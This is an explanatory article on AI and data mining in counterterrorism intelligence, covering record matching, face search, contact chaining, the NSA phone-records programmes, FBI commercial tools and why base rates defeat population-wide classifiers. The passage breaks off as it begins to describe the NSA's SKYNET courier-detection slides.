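# Artificial Intelligence in Counterterrorism Intelligence: How It Works, Where It Fails and Who Oversees It

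## What counterterrorism analysts do and why machines are proposed

Counterterrorism intelligence is the work of collecting and analysing information to find, understand and stop terrorist plots. For a long time, police forces and intelligence agencies did most of this work by reading informants' reports, intercepted messages, travel records and letters from worried neighbours. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, agencies have come to hold more information than their staff can read, and they have turned to software to search, rank and, more recently, summarise it. People call nearly all of this software artificial intelligence (AI), including programs that match names across databases, models that score people or messages for risk, image recognition, and large language models, which are trained on text and can translate, summarise, answer questions and draft documents.

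In the United States, the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which Congress wrote into law in 2004, pools and analyses terrorism intelligence from across the government. It may not direct operations, and it leaves purely domestic terrorism to other agencies. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates terrorism inside the country and makes arrests. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence abroad, much of it from human sources. In Britain, MI5, the domestic security service, investigates suspects and relies on the police to arrest them, while GCHQ intercepts communications.

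### One lead from start to finish

In an invented but ordinary case, a shopkeeper in Leeds phones the police about a customer who paid cash for a large quantity of hydrogen peroxide, a bleach that bomb-makers have also used. The shopkeeper has a name for the customer, J. Harris, and a mobile number.

An analyst reads the note of the call and decides whether it is a counterterrorism matter. Most such calls have an innocent explanation, such as a hairdresser or a man with algae in his pond. If she closes it at this stage, quite possibly nobody will look at it again.

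She keeps it open and runs some queries. A query searches data an agency already holds for a name, number, address or other term. Some of that data comes from old investigations, and some is bulk data, meaning large data sets, such as airline passenger lists, in which most records concern people who are not under suspicion. The analyst chooses which databases to search and which spellings to try, and she judges whether the J. Harris in a 2019 case file is the J. Harris from the shop. She cannot tell from an empty result alone whether the agencies know nothing about him or she searched badly. An American analyst would face extra rules when searching for an American's messages in data the government had collected under Section 702, the law on surveillance of foreigners abroad.

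If the phone number turns up in the old file, the analyst has to rank the lead against all the others, because there are never enough surveillance teams. She or her software may flag an innocent person, which is a false positive. He loses his privacy, and the agency ties up a team it needed elsewhere. A real threat that goes unflagged is a false negative.

If the lead ranks high enough, investigators work outward from Harris using link analysis, which maps who is connected to whom through calls, payments, travel or shared addresses. They have to decide how far to go, because if everyone on the map has a hundred contacts, two steps from Harris take in ten thousand people, nearly all of whom have never heard of him. Reading his messages is a separate step that needs a warrant.

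When the analyst writes her report, she has to separate what the agency knows from what she infers, say how sure she is, and decide which inconvenient facts the reader must see. She also decides who gets the report and in how much detail, since a detailed report can expose the source of the information. The police may arrest Harris. A border agency may want him on a watchlist, a government list of known or suspected terrorists that officials use to screen travellers and others. Or the agency may just store the file, where someone else's search could find it later.

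Every search in this example is subject-based, meaning it starts from a known person and works outward. A pattern-based search starts instead with a description of what a plotter's data might look like, perhaps chemical purchases followed by a new phone and a trip abroad, and looks for matches across a whole population. Both are called AI or data mining, and people often defend one with examples of the other. Pattern-based searches are much less likely to succeed, because terrorists are so rare that even a good profile flags mostly innocent people.

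### The Detroit airliner

Most arguments for machine help go back to a case in which agencies received leads but made mistakes in checking them. In December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, from Nigeria, tried to set off an incendiary device on an aircraft approaching Detroit, but it failed to detonate. The month before, his father had told American officials in Nigeria that he feared his son had fallen in with extremists. The agencies also had separate intelligence that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen wanted to attack the United States.

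According to the House Intelligence Committee's bipartisan *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), analysts at both the CIA and NCTC could see the information about Abdulmutallab before the flight, but nobody put it together. President Obama called it "a failure to integrate and understand the intelligence that we already had". The White House said that the CIA and NCTC staff responsible for watchlisting "did not search all available databases", that a finished intelligence report went out late, and that searches on Abdulmutallab's name and identifying details appear to have been incomplete or faulty.

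The Abdulmutallab case became the standard argument for using machines because a program could have searched every database for his name the night it arrived, and again whenever a new record came in. But fairly ordinary software can repeat a search and allow for spelling variations. The harder task was to recognize, before the flight, that one father's worry and a general warning about Yemen belonged together. The case shows that there was a true connection to find, but not how many other names the same program would have tied to Yemen that month, or what analysts would have done with them all.

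A month before the Detroit attempt, Nidal Hasan, an Army major, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. Reports at the time indicated that he had been in contact with a known terrorist in Yemen. The House Intelligence Committee notes that this information was not available to all the agencies, which is a different failure from the one in the Detroit case. Software cannot join records that one agency keeps from another. In 2012 the government responded to both attacks by widening NCTC's power to obtain, keep and analyse data from federal databases. The committee regards it as an open question whether the new rules properly balance that power against Americans' privacy.

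Agencies are still reluctant to share raw data. AFCEA's *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next ‘Failure of Imagination’*, a 2026 article from an association for military and intelligence professionals, quotes Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA executive, who doubts that the intelligence community as a whole is ready to pool its raw information for AI tools. She explains that agencies want to protect their sources, and that FBI files contain material on Americans that the CIA should not see in most circumstances. The same article includes the boldest version of the Detroit argument. Lt. Col. Mark Bailey asks readers to imagine that in 2000 an AI system had linked the repeated U.S. entries of Mohamed Atta, who led the 9/11 hijackers, with his suspicious contacts abroad. Bailey says the system might not have given certainty but could have moved Atta up the list for closer scrutiny, and he raises the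 risk of false positives. The system he describes would help analysts rank suspects, and its value depends on how long the list would have been.

### The current case for AI

The case for using machines now rests more on workload than on Detroit. In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum (2025), described near-record volumes of terrorism investigations, though he did not give the number. He said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020 and intervened in many hundreds of developing threats. One in five of the previous year's 232 terrorism arrests were of children under 17. The number of people under investigation for work on behalf of hostile states had risen by 35 per cent in a year. By McCallum's next annual speech, in October 2026, counterterrorism and work against hostile states were "pretty much of equal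 scale", according to Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*, so the two now compete for staff. Counter Terrorism Policing, the British police network that works with MI5, has put the national threat level at "severe" since April 2026, meaning that an attack is highly likely.

The volume of material is growing too, and the House Intelligence Committee says that American agencies underuse vast quantities of open source information. This is information that anyone can see or buy, including social media posts and data sold by brokers. It already contributes to 20 per cent of the President's Daily Brief, the president's morning intelligence summary.

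More material doesn't always mean more clues, however. McCallum said his investigations now mostly concern individuals and small groups rather than the larger networks that used to be the norm. The House committee says that attackers who radicalise at home, often online and alone, may buy a knife or hire a vehicle legally, plan very little and leave almost no warning. It adds that the reforms after 2001 focused on connections among foreign plotters, which these attackers often do not have. Link analysis has little to work with in such cases, and the committee looks instead to cooperation with local police, reports from the community and behavioural threat assessments.

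The committee reports recent cuts in the number of intelligence officers, as the agencies shift resources towards rivalry with China and Russia, and it worries that expertise will be lost. This is in part an argument for using machines, but to make up for lost expertise the committee wants the government to look again at a reserve corps of former intelligence officers whom it could call back in an emergency. Smaller teams also leave fewer people to check what the machines produce.

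In August 2026 the committee called on the intelligence agencies to speed up their "responsible adoption" of advanced AI and to invest in secure tools for collection, analysis and warning. Its conditions were rigorous testing, human oversight, and strong protections for privacy and civil liberties. In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, shares responsibility for those protections. The committee also wants systems with built-in AI from trusted vendors, so that agencies can share data and threat indicators in real time. It says the agencies should hurry because the United States must stay ahead of its adversaries. That need doesn't establish that any particular tool is good, which is presumably why testing comes first among the conditions.

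Jamil Jaffer, who runs the National Security Institute at George Mason University's law school, told the committee in May 2026 that the government should let the technology industry "in the door", work closely with it and expect more from it in return. He complained that firms call themselves American when they want Washington's help but global when Washington wants theirs. Jaffer also wants the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, to shrink to a small team focused on a few things, above all integration. The two proposals fit together because, if private firms lead the development of AI, as the committee agrees they do, the agencies will mostly buy it, and someone has to make the systems work across agencies. The committee supports closer partnership but warns that commercial and security interests will often conflict, and that many technology firms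 lack the vetting to catch foreign spies on their own staff.

### What the tools are supposed to do

Supporters of AI tend to speak of speed and coverage in general terms, but some make specific claims. McCallum gave two examples from work that MI5 already does and said that AI tools make his teams more effective and efficient. The widest range of claims comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

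| Claim | Who makes it | What a test would have to count |
|---|---|---|
| Automated trawls "instantly" find the one image with a gun in it | McCallum | Guns missed, and false alarms per thousand images |
| Searches of suspects' messages find a buried phrase that reveals an assassination plot | McCallum | Share of such phrases found, including slang and code |
| AI processes messages, images, video and metadata far more efficiently than analysts alone | CSIS | Hours saved after people have checked the output |
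| AI transcribes a phone call, translates it and gives it a threat score | CSIS | Errors at each stage, and how often high scores mark real threats |
| AI connects fragmented data sets and picks out odd purchases, payments and journeys | CSIS | Wrong matches as well as right ones |
| AI better predicts when, where and against what kinds of target terrorists will strike | CSIS | Forecasts set against later attacks |

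Neither McCallum nor CSIS put a figure on any of these. McCallum's two are the easiest to believe and the narrowest. They concern images that MI5 has already collected and messages between people it already suspects, and an officer can see whether a picture shows a gun. Nobody can tell whether a threat score of 0.8 is right by looking at it, and Byman and Subrahmanian themselves caution that a high score does not mean a person will turn violent.

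### Sorting, drafting and acting

A good deal of confusion comes from treating three different proposals as one.

Some AI determines which material analysts review first, but they still read the original message or look at the original photograph. Both of McCallum's examples are of this kind. Sorting errors are hard to notice because they tend to occur among the low-ranked items that nobody opens.

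Other AI systems draft analysts' judgements. In the Leeds case, a language model would read the file and write the paragraph on who Harris is and what he probably intends, and the analyst would correct that view instead of forming one. David Cattler, a former NATO intelligence chief, raised a further problem for alliances in an interview with AFCEA. NATO's 32 members have 85 intelligence and security services among them. He asks how the allies will reconcile their conclusions in debate if each country uses a different model and the models disagree despite sharing some of the same data. He wants more safeguards and a human in the loop, and he warns that speed is not the same as success.

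AI could also act without any person making the decision. A system might add a name to a watchlist, block a boarding pass or start monitoring a phone because a score had crossed a threshold. This would be hard to reconcile with the House committee's condition of human oversight.

A sorting tool can become an acting one without any change to its code. If border officers stop every traveller the system flags and wave through everyone else, the flag determines who is stopped, even if the manual requires human review. Byman and Subrahmanian raise a similar concern about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. To know which of the three proposals is on offer, a buyer therefore has to watch how officers use the output.

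## Matching names and faces and linking records

In the Detroit case, State Department staff also misspelled Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's name after his father's warning, so they believed at first that he had no valid American visa, when in fact he did. The White House did not think the correct spelling alone would have led officials to revoke the visa, because somebody would also have had to connect the father's warning with the intelligence about Yemen. That connection is hard to make when a database lists one man as two people or has no match for him.

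For decades, software has been used to decide whether two records or photographs belong to the same person, and then to identify that person's contacts.

### Deciding whether two records belong to one person

Suppose the police learn that the man who bought the hydrogen peroxide in Leeds is John Harris, born on 14 March 1991. An analyst wants to know whether any of ten million older records are about him.

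A matching program starts by normalising names and dates, or putting them into a standard form. It removes accents and hyphens, identifies the surname, and determines whether 03/04/1991 is in March or April. Names from other alphabets are harder to normalise because clerks may spell the same Arabic name Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed.

The program then picks which records to compare. Checking every possible pair from two databases of ten million records each would take 100 trillion comparisons, so it normally compares only records that share something, such as a birth year or a code for how the surname sounds. One such code, Soundex, dates from 1918 and gives Harris, Haris and Hirsch the same value, H620. If two records of one man share none of these features, the program never compares them, and no one sees even a low score for the pair.

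For each pair of records it compares, the program checks the fields one by one. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two statisticians in Canada, set out the standard mathematics for this in 1969. Let *m* be the share of same-person pairs that agree on a field, and *u* the share of different-person pairs that agree on it. Agreement then adds log₂(*m*/*u*) points to the match score, and disagreement adds log₂((1−*m*)/(1−*u*)), which is normally negative. Each added point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person. Two adults picked at random have the same date of birth about one time in 20,000, so agreement on that field adds about 14 points. Agreement on town adds much less, because towns are large and people move.

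In this invented example, the database holds two possible matches. File A is a 2019 report that a man had asked online about detonators. The man is the same John Harris, but he was living in Bradford then and a clerk misspelled his name. File B is about a different John Harris, also of Bradford, who has the same date of birth and a conviction for assault.

| Field | Buyer | File A (same man) | Points | File B (a stranger) | Points |
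|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | John | Jon | 3 | John | 5 |
| Surname | Harris | Haris | 5 | Harris | 10 |
| Birth date | 14 March 1991 | 14 March 1991 | 14 | 14 March 1991 | 14 |
| Town | Leeds | Bradford | −2 | Bradford | −2 |
| Match score | | | 20 | | 27 |

The program merges records that score above a threshold. At a threshold of 25, it adds a stranger's assault conviction to the buyer's file, which is a false positive, and leaves out the detonator report that belongs there, which is a false negative. At 18 it merges all three records, and at 28 it merges none. No threshold adds the report without also adding the conviction, because the conviction scores higher.

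The program is nevertheless working as designed. Before it compares anything, the odds that a given record is the buyer's are about one in ten million. A score of 27 points multiplies those odds by 134 million, making them about 13 to 1 in favour, while a score of 20 multiplies them by about a million, leaving them at roughly 10 to 1 against. A match with a score of 27 is therefore wrong about 1 time in 14, and File B is one of those errors.

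Coincidences like File B are more common than they sound. In a country with 2,000 men called John Harris, born over a span of sixty years, there are about two million pairs of them, and in about 90 of those pairs both men have the same date of birth. Adding up points also assumes that the fields are independent, and often they aren't. Twins have the same surname and birth date and often the same town. Officials often enter 1 January for people without a birth certificate, so agreement on that date is worth far less than 14 points.

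Many systems therefore have a middle band of scores in which a clerk decides. If the program fuses the buyer's record with File B, the new record has two addresses and two phone numbers, so it will match more records in future, and some of those matches will also be wrong. It is safer to keep both files and store a link between them with its score, because somebody can delete the link later. Comparing another field helps most. The shopkeeper also had a mobile number, and if File A contains the same number, that is better evidence than any adjustment of the threshold could provide.

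### Copying other agencies' data

A program can only match records that it can access. Before 2012, NCTC had to promptly review the information on Americans that it took from other agencies' files, and discard within 180 days whatever had no link to terrorism. After the Detroit and Fort Hood attacks, the government raised the limit to five years. NCTC staff can log in to another agency's database, send that agency a list of search terms, or copy a whole data set if it is likely to contain significant terrorism information. Most people in a copied data set are there only because they travelled or applied for something.

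With its own copy, NCTC can repeat a query every night without asking anyone. Apart from privacy, the drawback is that copies go out of date. If the original agency corrects a birth date, the copy stays wrong until somebody refreshes it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has reviewed how NCTC handles these data sets. The board's list of its work, *Oversight Reports*, also includes reviews of two programmes in which a bad match has consequences for a traveller.

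PCLOB notes that Congress and the intelligence agencies credit the terrorist watchlist with helping to catch known or suspected terrorists, and that people on it struggle to contest their place because they cannot see the classified information behind it. A traveler may also be stopped through a matching error, because he has the same name as someone who is rightly on the list. He can apply for a redress number, which is added to his airline bookings to distinguish him from the person on the list.

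The other review concerned Customs and Border Protection, which matches airline booking records, including those of Americans, against terrorism information. The board looked at whether the agency was also running pattern-based searches on those records. The board closed the review in July 2024, after the agency made changes that the board said reduced the privacy risk to Americans.

### Searching for a face

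A face search uses a photograph instead of a name and birth date. The software finds the face, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and passes it through a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Engineers train the network on millions of photographs until pictures of the same person produce lists that are close together and pictures of different people produce lists that are far apart. The program measures the distance between the new list and each list in its gallery of known faces, then returns the nearest entries in order. A person reviews them and chooses one or none.

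A face recognition program set to return the twenty nearest faces will return twenty even if the person being sought is not in the gallery. An agency can avoid this by setting a minimum similarity score and ignoring any face that falls below it. How well this works depends on the size of the gallery.

When a machine at an airport checks a traveller against his passport photograph, it makes one comparison. A gallery search compares a face with every face in the gallery, and each comparison could produce a false match. If the system wrongly matches two strangers with probability *f*, and the gallery holds *N* strangers, the chance of at least one false match is 1−(1−*f*)^*N*. The table assumes that *f* is one in a million and that the person being searched for isn't in the gallery.

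| Faces in the gallery | Chance of at least one false match | False matches to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

The agency can raise the threshold until the false match rate is one in a billion, which brings the chance of a false match in the gallery of ten million back to 1 per cent. But more true matches will then fail too, especially those from blurred or badly lit pictures, which investigators often have. Clearview AI, an American company, sells searches of photographs it has copied from the public web, which it says number in the tens of billions. In a gallery of 30 billion, even a rate of one in a billion means about 30 false matches per search.

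A large gallery is much more useful in one respect: it is more likely to include the suspect. A gallery of police photographs cannot identify someone the police have never arrested. But the bigger the gallery, the more closely the nearest strangers in it resemble the suspect, and the harder it is for the person reviewing the list to choose. The software picked the candidates because they look like him, so the reviewer's opinion that one of them looks like him adds less than it seems to. Evidence other than the face, such as proof that the candidate was in Leeds that day, adds much more. The error rate also varies between groups of people, so a single figure for *f* hides a range.

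### Following contacts outward

Once the analyst knows which John Harris she has, she can look at who he knows. The simplest form of link analysis is contact chaining. She starts with one phone number, the seed, and collects every number that has had contact with it, then every number that has had contact with those, and so on.

If each person has 100 contacts, there are roughly 10,000 people within two steps of Harris and a million within three. Shared contacts reduce these totals, but phone numbers with a very large number of contacts, such as a bank's helpline or a busy takeaway, can increase them. If Harris has rung his bank, everybody else who rang it is two steps from him. Analysts can remove such numbers, but they may then miss a plotter who works at the takeaway.

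The list of 10,000 isn't much use by itself. Analysts look for someone on it who also turns up in another way, perhaps on the chain of a second suspect, but they have to allow for coincidence. If two unconnected suspects each have 10,000 people within two steps, scattered at random through a country of 60 million, chance alone would put only one or two people on both lists, so a name on both would be worth checking. If the suspects and all their contacts live in a city of 800,000, chance alone would put about 125 people on both.

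### What the phone records yielded

The best public evidence of what contact chaining finds comes from two programmes that the NSA no longer runs. In the first, American phone companies gave the agency records of nearly all their customers' calls, under a secret court's orders based on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records showed which number called which, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. Its analysts could start only from a number they had reason to link to a terrorist group, and until early 2014 they could trace contacts up to three steps from it.

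Officials defended the programme by pointing out how rarely they used it, with fewer than 300 seed numbers in 2012. If each number had 100 contacts, following the links from 300 seeds for three steps could in theory reach 300 million numbers. The true figure must have been far lower because the chains overlapped, but the number of searches is a poor guide to the number of people in the results.

After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme in 2013, officials said that the agency's surveillance had helped to prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events, a figure that covered more than phone records. The oversight board, which had access to classified briefings, reviewed the phone records programme separately and reported in January 2014. beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report on NSA Massive Metadata* quotes its main finding, that the board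 had identified no threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". The board also knew of no previously unknown plot that the programme had directly helped to discover.

The board found one case in seven years in which the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect. He was a taxi driver in San Diego who had sent money to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Otherwise the records mostly gave investigators more contacts of people they already knew about, or reassured them that a foreign plot had no connection to the United States. That reassurance had some value, but the board judged that the programme largely duplicated what the FBI was already doing. Three of the board's five members recommended that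 the government end it, and the other two dissented.

Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one under the USA Freedom Act. The phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order for each target and could follow contacts only two steps out. PCLOB's 2020 review reported that the NSA still received 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates and marketing calls. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million different phone numbers. The government reported 11 targets that year, or about 1.7 million numbers per target. If each number had 100 contacts, two steps would reach only 10,000. Numbers with a great many contacts probably account for much of the gap.

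The programme cost over $100 million in three years, according to PCLOB, and produced 15 intelligence reports. The FBI already had most of the information in them. PCLOB found that the records gave the bureau new information only twice. In one case the FBI looked into a person and took no further action, and in the other it opened a foreign intelligence investigation. The board acknowledged that call records should not be expected to produce as many reports as the contents of messages do, but the government had also noted the programme's limited relative value. This was partly because people who once phoned or texted now used messaging apps, and their calls no longer appeared in a phone company's records.

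Phone companies also sent the NSA some records it had no right to receive, and PCLOB describes errors that came back after the agency had worked hard to fix them. Chaining makes such errors worse, because if a company wrongly lists a number as a contact of the target, the next request brings in all of that number's contacts, who have no connection to him. In 2018 the NSA deleted all the call records it had collected under the programme. It stopped using the programme early in 2019, and Congress let the legal authority lapse in March 2020.

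No programme of the same design has replaced it. The FBI can still demand the records of a particular number from a phone company, and the NSA can still chain contacts through communications it collects abroad. The failure of the phone programmes does not show that all such collection fails. A 2026 staff report listed by PCLOB calls surveillance under Section 702, which yields the contents of foreigners' messages, one of the country's most valuable tools against foreign threats.

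The NSA's interest has meanwhile shifted towards analysing the data it already has. Its cybersecurity chief said in September 2026 that AI tools could speed up work that takes days or weeks, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (2026). The phone programmes, however, were already fast enough. Their problem was that they mostly produced information the FBI already had.

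### The tools the FBI buys

The FBI also buys access to data that private companies have already collected and matched. PCLOB's *Use of Open Source Information by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025) is the first comprehensive government report on this. The board's staff wrote it, and the board, which was short of members, did not vote on it. It covers only the FBI's counterterrorism work, and the staff say that several of the rules are too new for them to judge how well they work.

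The FBI's rules depend on how far an inquiry has got. An employee with a tip can search the internet, FBI files and paid databases if she has "a rational reason" that ties the search to a crime or a threat to national security. The next stage is an assessment, which requires an authorised purpose and a clear objective, but no particular facts or supervisor's approval. She can then set up recurring automatic searches and, in some circumstances, open an online account under a false identity. A full investigation, which the FBI calls predicated, requires evidence and a supervisor's approval, and only then can agents ask for a search warrant to intercept messages. It allows no additional open source methods, because agents can already use all of them during an assessment.

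Staff can use several commercial tools from the start, once they have had privacy training and a supervisor has approved their access. Accurint, from the data company LexisNexis, compiles reports on a person from bankruptcies, driving licences, property deeds and court cases, and a sister product draws on more than 10,000 police and public sources. LexisNexis treats its list of the databases Accurint searches as a trade secret, and the FBI does not know what is on it. An analyst who gets a clean-looking report on John Harris therefore cannot check all its sources or easily tell whether the company has combined two men. Experian, the credit company, sends the FBI its phone subscriber data every quarter. The data often include numbers from homes that people have since left, which help analysts trace someone but can also lead to false matches.

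The FBI regards three tools as a greater risk to privacy, and generally requires an open assessment or investigation before anyone uses them.

- Clearview AI, the face search company.
- Babel Street, into which FBI employees type their own search terms. A footnote adds that in some instances they may use it before opening an assessment, and does not say which.
- ZeroFox, which works the other way round: the FBI sends the company its search terms and the company does the searching.

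An assessment is a fairly low bar because an employee needs little to open one, but it creates a file, with a date and a stated purpose, that a supervisor can look at.

How employees record their searches varies from tool to tool. They must document their online work and add a note if the searches or the reasons for them change more than anyone could reasonably have expected. Supervisors check the most common assessments every 30 days to see whether they are progressing or should be closed, and review the files of full investigations every 90 days. The bureau also audits user accounts for the ordinary commercial tools once a year.

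The FBI does not check every search. It told PCLOB that doing so would require vendors to store its searches permanently, which would increase the privacy risk to the people it searched for. That is a fair reason not to leave a list of suspects with a private company, but a weaker reason for the FBI not to keep a full log of its own. Without one, a supervisor reading a case file sees only the searches that the employee chose to record.

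The staff found that the FBI does not buy continuous or real-time location tracking from phone, internet or electronic service companies. Smalley points out in *Privacy oversight board finds FBI does not buy real-time location data* that this does not rule out buying other location data, and that Babel Street sells information on where people have been. The FBI distinguishes continuous tracking from the location tags that people attach to their public posts. Whether the government should need a warrant for data that anyone else can buy is a separate, legal question.

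The FBI let the board publish large parts of its internal policies for the first time, but withheld the details of the tools it built itself. It also withheld how it uses the three riskiest tools, Clearview AI, Babel Street and ZeroFox, what extra safeguards apply to them, and how long it keeps the results. The FBI labels the material on these three commercial tools "controlled but unclassified", and the White House, Congress and the agencies concerned received it.

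There are also no figures for yield like those for the phone records. The report's appendix has a heading about how the FBI "has successfully used" the three tools, but the examples under it are hypothetical. In one, the FBI receives a tip that somebody has been talking online about attacking a school in an Oregon city. Analysts search social media for posts about the city that contain words such as "kill", "shoot" or "pipe bomb", from a list that FBI lawyers have reviewed. They read the results, discard the false positives and send the rest to the local field office, which may open an assessment or drop the matter.

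In another example, a witness reports three men in a blacked-out car photographing a church in Ohio, and gives the number plate. The FBI identifies the owner and finds several social media accounts associated with him that contain Islamic State propaganda and a photograph of him holding an assault rifle, so it opens an assessment. In a second version, the accounts show a man who is active in local civic groups, and the FBI closes the matter. Both versions depend on two assumptions, that the owner was in the car and that the accounts are his.

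## Scoring people to find unknown suspects

The FBI's hypothetical cases all start with something a person noticed, such as a threatening post or three men photographing a church. Link analysis also needs a phone number to start from. When nobody has noticed a plotter, an agency has nowhere to start. Since 2001, some officials have hoped that a pattern-based search of everyone's records would find such people. This kind of search usually relies on a classifier, a program that sorts people into groups by how closely their data resemble those of known cases.

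### How a program arrives at a score

Engineers begin with one group of people they think are terrorists and another they presume are innocent. They turn each person's records into numbers called features, such as trips abroad in a year or calls made at night. A training program then looks for the combination of features that best separates the two groups.

One common method is the random forest. The program builds several hundred decision trees, each from a random part of the known cases. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (did this phone visit more than five towns in a month?) that ends in a vote for "terrorist" or "not". A new person's score is the share of trees that vote "terrorist". The score is not the probability that the person is a terrorist, which may be far below 1 per cent even when the score is 0.8.

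The agency then picks a threshold and flags everybody above it. Sensitivity is the share of real plotters flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent people flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. The philosopher Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, points out that the right compromise depends on the job. Somebody filtering spam would rather let some junk through than lose a real message. A search for rare and very dangerous people has to avoid misses, he argues, so it will flag people broadly, including innocent ones.

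### Too few cases to learn from

Banks use classifiers to spot stolen credit cards, and they work well. The best-known argument against using the same method to find terrorists is *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Jeff Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM who worked on matching records, so he was not hostile to data analysis. Jonas and Harper note that fraud models learn from many thousands of known frauds a year, while major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years and each is planned and carried out differently.

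Banks also find out quickly whether they were right, because they can phone the customer. Engineers call such confirmed answers ground truth, and the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that they are rarely available for terrorism. An agency can't phone a suspect to check, and if it investigates him and finds nothing, he may be innocent or careful. The labels given to past cases can also reflect the prejudices of whoever chose the suspects.

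With so few cases, a program can easily learn an irrelevant pattern. Müller gives the example of a training set in which all the suspects happen to share a feature unrelated to why they are suspects. If five of the seven known plotters bought their phones from the same shop, the program may start flagging the shop's other customers.

Testing has the same problem. Engineers can't fairly test a program on the people it learned from, because it may have memorised them. They can leave out one known case, train on the others and see whether the program finds the missing one, then repeat this for each case. But if it finds six out of seven, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 42 per cent to over 99 per cent. The known cases are also only the people who were caught, often from a single group that shared contacts and habits. A good result shows that the program can find another member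 of that group, but the next plotter may have no connection to it. The National Research Council committee treated success on past terrorists as the minimum a tool should achieve, since it doesn't show that the tool would detect unprecedented attacks.

Jonas and Harper retell a story that shows how hindsight can make a method look better than it is. Days after the 11 September attacks, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched its records for people in America whose characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorism. Ethnicity and religion were key elements. He eventually produced a list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, which included five of the hijackers.

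Jonas and Harper's objection that more than 99 per cent of the list was wrong is weak on its own, because in August 2001 an agency would have been delighted to have 1,200 names that included five of the 19 hijackers. Their better objection is that Asher drew up his list when everyone already knew who the attackers were and how they had worked. Nobody knows what he would have searched for a month earlier, or how many of the five he would have found.

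### Precision in a whole population

Suppose, generously, that engineers overcome all this and build a classifier that flags 90 per cent of plotters and only 1 per cent of innocent people. An analyst who opens a flagged file wants to know the chance that it belongs to a plotter. This is the precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and it depends on the base rate, the share of the people searched who really are plotters:

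precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In a country of 50 million people with 500 plotters, the base rate is one in 100,000. If the program finds 450 of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it flags about 500,000 people who are not plotters. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are plotters, is 450 out of roughly 500,450, or 0.09 per cent.

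If an analyst needs an eight-hour day to investigate each flag, the flags take four million hours. At 1,600 working hours a year, that is a year's work for about 2,500 analysts, or nearly 9,000 hours for each plotter found. Spending ten minutes on each file would take only 52 analysts, but ten minutes is rarely enough to tell a plotter from a frequent traveler.

Now suppose the agency runs the same program only on people someone has already referred to it, such as the customer in the Leeds shop. Of these 40,000 people, 400 are plotters.

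| | Whole population | People already referred |
|---|---|---|
| People searched | 50,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Plotters among them | 500 | 400 |
| Base rate | 0.001% | 1% |
| Plotters flagged | 450 | 360 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 500,000 | 396 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 48% |
| Hours at eight per flag | 4 million | about 6,000 |

Four analysts could now check every flag within a year, and nearly half of the flags would be right. In both searches, a flag multiplies the odds that a person is a plotter by 90, just as a matching score multiplies the odds that two records belong to the same person. This raises a chance of one in 100 to nearly even, but a tiny chance remains tiny. To get the same precision from the whole population, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from one in 100 to about one in 100,000.

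Shopkeepers, relatives and informants have done most of the narrowing before the program starts. This is why triage, using scores to decide which existing leads to look at first, can succeed where searching a population fails. The example overstates how well triage would work in practice, because innocent people who get referred tend to look more suspicious than their neighbours. If the program wrongly flags 10 per cent of these innocent people instead of 1 per cent, the precision falls to about 8 per cent, still some 90 times higher than in the population search.

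Triage also misses people. The program gives low scores to 40 of the 400 plotters in the pile, and the agency loses them if it closes their files. If the country has 500 plotters in all, another 100 are not in the pile because nobody reported them. Triage can never find these people, and officials wanted the population search in order to catch them. That search would flag about 90 of them, along with half a million innocent people.

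The critics and the scientists reached similar conclusions. The National Research Council committee called automated terrorist identification "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". It found pattern-based data mining useful mainly, if not only, for helping people decide where to send scarce investigators, and said that nobody should be arrested, searched or denied a right based on a data mining result alone. Jonas had written on his blog in 2006 that data mining can be quite useful for setting priorities when a government has too many subjects, such as hundreds of thousands of people with expired visas.

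### Couriers in Pakistan

The most detailed public record of an attempt to search a population is the NSA's *skynet courier detection via machine learning*, a set of slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published. The agency had the phone details of a handful of couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and wanted to know whether it could find other people who used their phones in similar ways, without following any calls from known numbers. It looked at about 55 million phones that it had seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

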